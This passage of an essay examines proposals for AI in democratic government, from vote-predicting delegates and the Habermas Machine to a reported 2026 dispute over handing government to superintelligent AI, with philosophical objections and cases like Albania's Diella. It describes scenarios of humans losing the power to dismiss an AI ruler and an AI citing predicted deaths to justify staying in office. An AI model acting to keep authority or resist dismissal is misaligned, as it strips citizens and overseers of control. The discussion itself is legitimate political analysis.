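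Discussion is supposed to change people's views as well as report them. In the earlier example of the plan to track every car, many citizens discovered how much they valued privacy only when they argued about the bill. A perfect predictor might be able to forecast the views they would reach after arguing, but those views could depend on whom they happened to talk to. The same person might support the plan after meeting a bereaved parent and oppose it after meeting a journalist whom the police had followed. If so, there would be no single considered view to predict. Even if there were, people would have to live under a conclusion they had never reached and might be unable to explain. As Low and colleagues acknowledge, a platform on which agents do most of the deliberating may do little to change the people those agents represent.

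People can also surprise a predictor when they choose for themselves. If officials seal their predictions in an envelope, hold the referendum and then find that every prediction was correct, the voters have lost nothing, because each could have voted differently. But if the officials cancel the referendum and use the predictions instead, nobody gets that chance. Publishing the predictions beforehand could also make them wrong. A lifelong Labour voter who learned that the system had counted her as Labour might vote for someone else to show that the party couldn't take her for granted.

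Predicting votes instead of holding an election also changes who can check the result. Rival parties can watch a count of paper ballots and demand a recount, but the only direct way to check a million predicted votes is to hold the vote.

### The people who never take part

These arguments compare predictions with an election in which everybody votes, but no such election exists. In the British general election of 2024, about four in ten registered voters did not vote. Young and poor people are less likely to vote, so politicians have less reason to care what they want. A defender of software delegates can say that an imperfect guess about these people's wishes is better than none. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) considers whether AI representatives of people who abstain could make up for low turnout.

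This is the best argument for predicting votes, but it runs into some of the problems above. Poor and less educated people were among those whom Peng and colleagues' twins predicted worst. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* reports that such errors can affect results much more under ordinary majority voting than under other methods. Also, some people abstain because they dislike every candidate or don't want to endorse the system. A delegate that voted on their behalf would get their decision wrong, even if it correctly predicted which party they disliked least.

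Instead of adding predicted votes to the count, a parliament could publish an estimate of what non-voters want alongside each election result, then send researchers to ask some of them whether it was right. The estimate would make their absence harder to ignore without anyone voting in their name.

### The Habermas Machine

Predictions can also help people choose together. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements that a divided group might accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the system with 5,734 people in Britain.

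Each member of a small group, usually five people, writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines these predicted rankings like votes in an election. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves. They write criticisms of the winning draft, the system produces revised statements, and they rank those too.

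To compare the system with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups a mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing statements that the group liked. The other members preferred the Habermas Machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. That is a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators, but the machine took only seconds. Groups also moved closer to agreement after using it, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. The researchers found similar shifts in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were chosen to resemble the British population.

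The Habermas Machine predicts preferences as a software delegate does, but it uses the predictions only to decide which drafts to show. If it misjudges someone, that person can rank a draft last and write what is wrong with it. The predictions still have some influence, because nobody can choose a draft that the system has discarded. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay about the system, warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write standard English. It suggests that the system could account for how uncertain its predictions are for each person when it combines the rankings.

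*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for this general approach, in which AI helps citizens express and understand views instead of speaking on their behalf. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, says such systems should also strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. The Habermas Machine does little for these relationships because its users write in private and never talk to each other. A citizens' assembly could easily let its members argue face to face and ask the system for a draft only when they are ready to write something down.

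## The 2026 dispute over handing government to AI

People who use the Habermas Machine still make the final choice themselves. In the autumn of 2026, AI researchers, executives and writers argued in public about whether humanity should one day transfer government, or other final decisions, to AI systems more capable than people, which they called handover. Futarchy would let markets choose the means to aims set by voters, whereas the most ambitious form of handover would let an AI choose the aims too.

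### How the dispute unfolded

In October the blogger Scott Alexander defended handover in an essay, *Against Against Handover*, arguing that the state is a service provider. On this view, people should judge a government by how well it serves them, as they judge a water company, and have no more reason to insist on human ministers than on human meter readers. The fifth of several forms of handover he described, titled "God", has people build a godlike AI and satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, meaning that it has the goals they hoped to give it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes his suggestion that they could then simply tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

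Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, attacked this outlook in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He added that people agree this future is inevitable but do not agree that it is good. As evidence against inevitability, he said that someone who believed in it five or ten years ago, if told what today's systems can do, would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. But he conceded that many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned if companies run by AI start to outperform those run by humans. The essay version, Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), appeared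 on OpenAI's website on 18 November with a note that the views were his own.

Ruxandra Teslo published her essay on 11 November, after someone who builds AI at a large company told her that he would not choose permanent rule by an AI, but saw no alternative once superintelligence exists and thought it better than everyone dying. Teslo objected that nobody had explained what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would get to consent to it. Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that she puts support for handover in the AI safety community at 30–40%, which is one observer's estimate and not a survey result.

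In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They said some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

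Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that government by AI would be a "terrible idea" and that the case against autocracy applies to it equally (Open Magazine, *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance*, 2026). Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, explains the comparison by saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, this would not justify giving up self-determination. Estlund rejects the argument from accuracy in almost the same terms.

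But Amodei also distinguished governing from automating a task. His examples of such tasks in Mills's second report, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), are driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He thought giving AI more freedom to act was clearly desirable in many such cases, though he would limit its freedom to build more powerful AI systems. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different.

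Those rivals had been just as firm. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called gradual handover a "terrible idea". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as saying that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". All three companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, and have reason to reassure a public growing hostile to AI. Their leaders' statements are therefore weak evidence of what the companies will do.

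### How much to make of the denial

Axios stood by its report, and critics disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Williams does not believe it, and argues that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that the denial matches everything he knows Amodei to have said in public.

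The earlier remarks that Axios collected mostly support Mowshowitz. In February, Amodei told the *New York Times* that people would want AI to take charge where lives and safety are at stake, which could easily refer to tasks such as driving. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "ordering humans or other AI systems around". Mills quotes enough of the passage to show that he was talking about who would lead scientific research projects, although the phrase sounds like government out of context. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* comes closer to describing government by AI, with an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Deciding who gets what is a value question, and much of politics is about it. But Amodei presented this as one possible future and said that the AI's judgements could be derived from human values.

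The report about some of Anthropic's employees could still be true, since they may disagree with their chief executive. Opinions also differ within companies. Mowshowitz notes that Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, disowned the silent consensus, and that Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon", remarked that opposing handover in principle is easy, but that organisations of every kind end up giving more of themselves to AI because those that do are the ones that succeed.

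Mowshowitz has a harsher complaint about all the companies. He thinks their leaders know handover is unwanted but have no stable alternative except not building superintelligent AI. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology at all, and nobody has voted on that. In February Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day have some input into Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have, but said he wouldn't do this yet because legislatures are so slow. Lovely's point holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a company can oppose government by AI and still make, without public consent, the decisions that determine whether people will be able to avoid it.

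### What the public says

Pollsters have rarely asked about handover itself, but they have asked about milder versions. In 2019 researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in several European countries about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and a quarter were somewhat or totally in favour. In 2021 they asked about replacing some members of the national parliament with an AI that had access to respondents' data. 51% of Europeans and 66% of Spaniards were in favour, while 69% of British respondents were against.

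The questions differ, so support did not necessarily double in two years. A person who dislikes politicians may want fewer of them, and an AI with a fifth of the seats could still lose every vote. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about three-quarters of Americans said AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and about six in ten said it should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country. Most respondents had probably never heard of the distinction between predicting outcomes and choosing aims, but their answers come close to it.

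### The case for handover at its strongest

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars had a quarter as many fatal crashes as human drivers, replacing human drivers would save about 30,000 lives a year. Waiting ten years out of attachment to driving would lead to about 300,000 avoidable deaths, and someone who refuses the change has to explain to the victims' families what justified them. The same reasoning applies to diagnosis if a machine misses fewer tumours than a radiologist does.

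A defender of handover can say that government is no different in kind. Ministers also make mistakes that kill people, such as locking down too late or leaving a flood barrier unrepaired. If an AI would make fewer of these mistakes, keeping ministers in charge would cause deaths too, even though nobody can name the victims. On the service-provider view, citizens would lose very little from handover, because a single voter among 50 million has practically no influence on who governs, and most people want safe streets more than a share in managing them.

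This argument doesn't require the AI to have special insight into morality. The AI could ask people what they want, predict what they would say on matters they had no time to consider, and look for policies that serve everyone's aims better than today's do. It could also avoid some familiar vices of politicians, such as taking bribes, putting off problems until after the next election, and enjoying their status.

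The defender is right that if AI systems become better at government, keeping human beings in charge will sometimes lead to worse results, including deaths in some years. Amodei has accepted a version of this. Mills reports Amodei's view that people will often want to keep control even where an AI would decide better. Opponents of handover therefore have to show that something else matters enough to justify worse results, or that the comparison with cars is misleading.

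### Who chooses the destination?

A passenger in a self-driving car chooses where to go and can get out. Suppose a family sets off to visit a grandmother, and the car correctly predicts that they would enjoy a day at the beach more. If it takes them to the beach, it hasn't given them a safer way to visit her, even if it drives faultlessly and they do enjoy the day more. Alexander's "God" would be like this car, because the instruction is meant to let the AI choose the direction.

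The comparison also depends on a kind of track record that governments don't have. Companies can test cars over millions of miles and count the crashes, which everyone agrees are bad. A country has one government at a time, and its citizens disagree about which results count as failures.

A defender could give up the "God" version and let voters set the AI's goals. This brings back a problem with futarchy, because a very capable AI would be very good at sacrificing whatever voters leave out of their stated aims. It would help if the AI asked voters questions about what they want, but the more often it had to ask, the less of the government it would have taken over.

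So the analogy supports Amodei's position on tasks better than handover, but tasks are hard to separate from government. A self-driving car needs a setting for how much to slow down near a playground, which trades a few seconds of everyone's time against a small risk to children. In a health service, one program might estimate the benefits of a drug, another might choose which patients to call in first, and a third might draft next year's budget. Each could look like a technical task, even though together they would decide who waits for treatment. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, warns that people can lose power in this way while still voting for their representatives. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari similarly fears that within twenty years nobody will understand the financial and political systems that run their lives.

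### Where Raz's conditions pull apart

Raz's two conditions are more precise than the comparison with cars. The normal justification thesis concerns whether people would do better by obeying, and the independence condition concerns whether it is more important that they decide for themselves.

| Decision | Could a very accurate AI meet the normal justification thesis? | Does the independence condition permit its authority? |
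|---|---|---|
| When to close a flood barrier | Yes | Yes |
| How to route ambulances | Yes | Yes |
| Which language schools should teach in | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Whether to unite with a neighbouring country | Perhaps | Probably not |
| Whether to close schools in an epidemic | Yes, at least for the forecasts | Disputed |

As AI systems improve, they could meet the first condition on more matters, perhaps on nearly all of them. Improvement has no direct effect on the second condition. For example, a country's choice of language for its schools is still just as much its own after somebody finds a better way to make it. An argument for handover that cites only better performance therefore doesn't address the second condition.

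But the second condition is a comparison, so the stakes matter. Many people would accept a slightly worse school system in order to choose it themselves, but fewer would accept 100,000 avoidable deaths in an epidemic for the same reason. If human governments became catastrophically worse than an AI, a follower of Raz might have to accept the AI's authority over matters that now seem to belong to the public.

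The condition is also hard to apply to whole countries. Raz's examples concern people running their own lives, such as a nephew choosing a wife. In a referendum on union with a neighbouring country, each voter has one vote among millions, and the losing side has to live with a result it opposed. A supporter of handover may ask what these people would lose if an AI decided instead. Anyone who answers must explain why losing to one's fellow citizens is better than losing to a machine that is right more often.

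### A kind master

Philip Pettit, a political philosopher, gives one explanation in *Republicanism* (1997). On his account, freedom is the absence of domination, and someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices and you have no control over how they do it. His best-known example is the slave of a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave is still unfree, because the slave lives well only while the master stays kind.

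An accurate and benevolent AI ruler looks a lot like the kind master. Better predictions would make its orders more welcome but would not give anyone control over them. The objection therefore applies even if the AI's predictions are perfectly accurate.

Defenders can reply that engineers might build an AI whose goals, unlike a master's mood, could not change. That would remove the fear of a sudden turn to cruelty, but it would make the people's position worse in one way. If they came to want something the designers had not foreseen, they would have no means of getting it. Another reply is that only an agent with a will of its own can dominate anyone, and an AI has none, so living under one would be more like living with the weather. But people build AIs, and if an AI has no will of its own, whoever can rewrite its instructions has the master's power.

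The philosopher Thomas Simpson made a more troublesome objection in 2017. In a democracy, any large enough group of citizens could band together and do what it liked to everyone else, so democracy seems to fail Pettit's standard too. Pettit's followers can answer that courts, elections and protest make such power hard to use. That is true, but this answer makes non-domination a matter of degree, and a constitution could in principle place similar checks on an AI.

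### Does a machine rank above anyone?

Niko Kolodny's objection to expert rule concerns the relation between rulers and ruled. In *Rule Over None* (2014) and *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that democracy matters because it helps citizens live together without some being the inferiors of others. If graduates had two votes and everyone else had one, a shop assistant without a degree would have less say than a graduate over laws that both had to obey, and this would be objectionable even if the laws improved.

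Oddly, the argument implies that perfect rule by a machine might be better for social equality than an election that rich donors can sway. If an AI made every decision and nobody could influence it, all citizens would have the same political power, namely none. The shop assistant and the graduate would be equals, as they are when a lottery assigns school places. Nobody would rank below the AI either, if it is not the sort of thing that can have a rank in society.

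This argument concerns a machine that nobody controls, and no such machine is in prospect. Companies write the documents that describe how their models should behave, decide what to train them on and can replace them. Lovely mentions that Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude. Anthropic had the power to decide what to do with their answers. If a company's model governed a country, the people who controlled its training would stand above everyone else in the way Kolodny objects to, whatever they intended.

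If an AI eventually became independent of its makers and were a person, or something like one, Kolodny's worry would return in another form, because all human beings would be equal to one another but beneath the same superior. Elon Musk has predicted that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". A well-kept Labrador is served very well by its owner and is equal to every other Labrador in the house. Most people would find that a poor description of citizenship, which suggests that they want more from citizenship than equality among the ruled.

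### Rule that nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher and legal scholar John Danaher adapts Estlund's case against epistocracy to software. Algocracy is his term for government in which algorithms collect and organise the information that decisions depend on, and so come to shape or limit what people do. He worries that these systems may gather data without people's knowledge and, more fundamentally, that their reasoning may be beyond human understanding. He argues that a public decision is legitimate only if the people it affects can understand it and take part in making it. As officials rely more on systems that nobody can follow, their decisions may produce good results but lose that legitimacy.

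Keeping a human expert in the process doesn't necessarily help, because if only a few specialists understand the system, everyone else has exchanged one authority they can't question for another. Danaher also considers improving people's abilities or pairing people with machines, but doubts that either would remove the problem.

Existing governments are hardly transparent. Few citizens could explain how their income tax works, and a patient AI could explain it to each of them at whatever length they liked. Danaher's argument has to account for this advantage. But a law that people could understand if they took the trouble is different from a decision whose actual grounds no human can grasp. The AI's explanation of such a decision would be a simplified story that nobody could check against the actual grounds, and people find such stories persuasive whether or not they are true.

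### Someone to answer for it

When ministers closed schools in 2020, they sometimes shifted responsibility onto scientists, but a public inquiry could still call them to give evidence, and voters could remove them. An AI can produce reasons for a decision, and engineers can switch it off. But it is much less clear that an AI can answer for the decision, which involves admitting a wrong, owing something to the people harmed and having something to lose.

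Some of this is about incentives. A minister who fears losing office has a reason to take care, but a well-designed AI might be careful without that fear. The rest concerns the people harmed. A mother whose son died because of a bad decision may want to hear from someone who could have acted differently. If officials tell her that they have corrected the model, the correction may prevent other deaths, but nobody has taken responsibility for her son's.

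Ball proposes that any high-stakes AI action that affects bystanders' safety or property must be traceable to a responsible human or a human-controlled organisation. This is sensible for a delivery drone that injures someone, but it works less well for a whole government. A minister who signs 10,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has just under three seconds for each. That is too little time to prevent a scandal, although the minister could still resign over one.

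### Could people take the power back?

Many of these objections lose force if people can dismiss the AI. An elected parliament could appoint a system for four years, set its goals and replace it if voters were unhappy. Parties might compete by offering different systems. This would be delegated authority, and citizens would be more like employers than like Pettit's slave. Voters have already been offered something similar. In the British general election of 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and got 179 votes after promising to let software gather constituents' views and guide his votes in Parliament.

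The serious question is whether voters would keep the power to dismiss an AI government. Suppose that in each four-year term there is a 5% chance that this power becomes unusable without voters noticing. The chance that they still have it after twenty terms (eighty years) is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Even with a 1% chance per term, it is only about 82%. These per-term risks are invented, but the asymmetry is real, because voters can choose to give up the power later but can't vote to get it back once it is lost.

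A country could lose the power to dismiss its AI without a coup. After a generation, few officials might remember how to run a tax system by hand, so dismissing the AI would close hospitals that depend on tax revenue. The country might also fear falling behind a rival that kept its own AI in charge. The AI might control much of what voters read about its performance, and brief conversations with a chatbot can already change people's moral views for weeks.

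Ball's deeper reason is that rulers have always needed soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers, all of whom could refuse to cooperate. If machines do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centres produce the revenue, a state may no longer need people's cooperation. He borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written rights that no one has the power to enforce, and a clause allowing voters to dismiss the AI would be a good example.

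In reply, a supporter of handover can point out that human rulers have often cancelled elections, and that an AI might leave office more reliably than a general would. Developers can train an AI to step down when told to, and Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want people to be able to oversee their systems. But this obedience is hard to reconcile with the argument from accuracy. Suppose an AI predicted that its dismissal would cause 100,000 deaths. Its authority would be revocable only if it still had to step down when the voters told it to, and in that case its right to rule could not have come from its accuracy.

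A referendum on permanent handover would have a similar weakness. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be free to sell himself into slavery. A permanent handover would be harder to justify, because the voters would also be giving up the freedom of people who had voted against it and people who had not yet been born.

### What governments have delegated so far

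The most famous AI in government is Diella, an assistant that Albania introduced in January 2025 to help people obtain official documents online. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as the minister for public procurement and promised that it would make government contracts free of corruption. Diella's avatar gave a speech to parliament while opposition members protested. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a politician still answered for it legally. Rama also said that decisions on contracts would move to Diella step by step.

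In October he announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament. In December a court placed the head of the state agency that had developed Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected rigging of the agency's contracts. The allegations are about people and aren't evidence that the software made a corrupt decision. But the case illustrates why replacing a minister with software may not remove corruption, since officials still write the specifications, choose the suppliers and maintain the system.

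Most other uses are more modest. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* reports that the French government produced a model to help parliament deal with amendments, and that 20% of staff in American state legislatures said they used AI while another 40% were considering it. The essay argues that such tools can strengthen individual members or party leaders, depending on whose positions they help to write. People watching for a machine to take over could easily miss this shift of power between people.

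Australia's "Robodebt" scheme delegated much more with far simpler software. From 2015 it calculated overpaid benefits by spreading each recipient's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A more accurate system would have avoided this error, but the scheme ended after people who owed nothing went to court, not because its accuracy improved. In 2023 a royal commission published its findings after questioning the ministers and officials responsible.

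Some laws already reserve certain decisions for humans. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so having a person merely approve the result isn't enough. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

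Since 2017, Germany's general law on administrative procedure has allowed officials to automate a decision completely only if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement. A computer may therefore calculate a fee from a fixed table, but it may not decide alone whether a family's hardship is bad enough to waive the fee. The rule does not depend on the computer's accuracy, so it would apply even to one that predicted perfectly how the family would cope.
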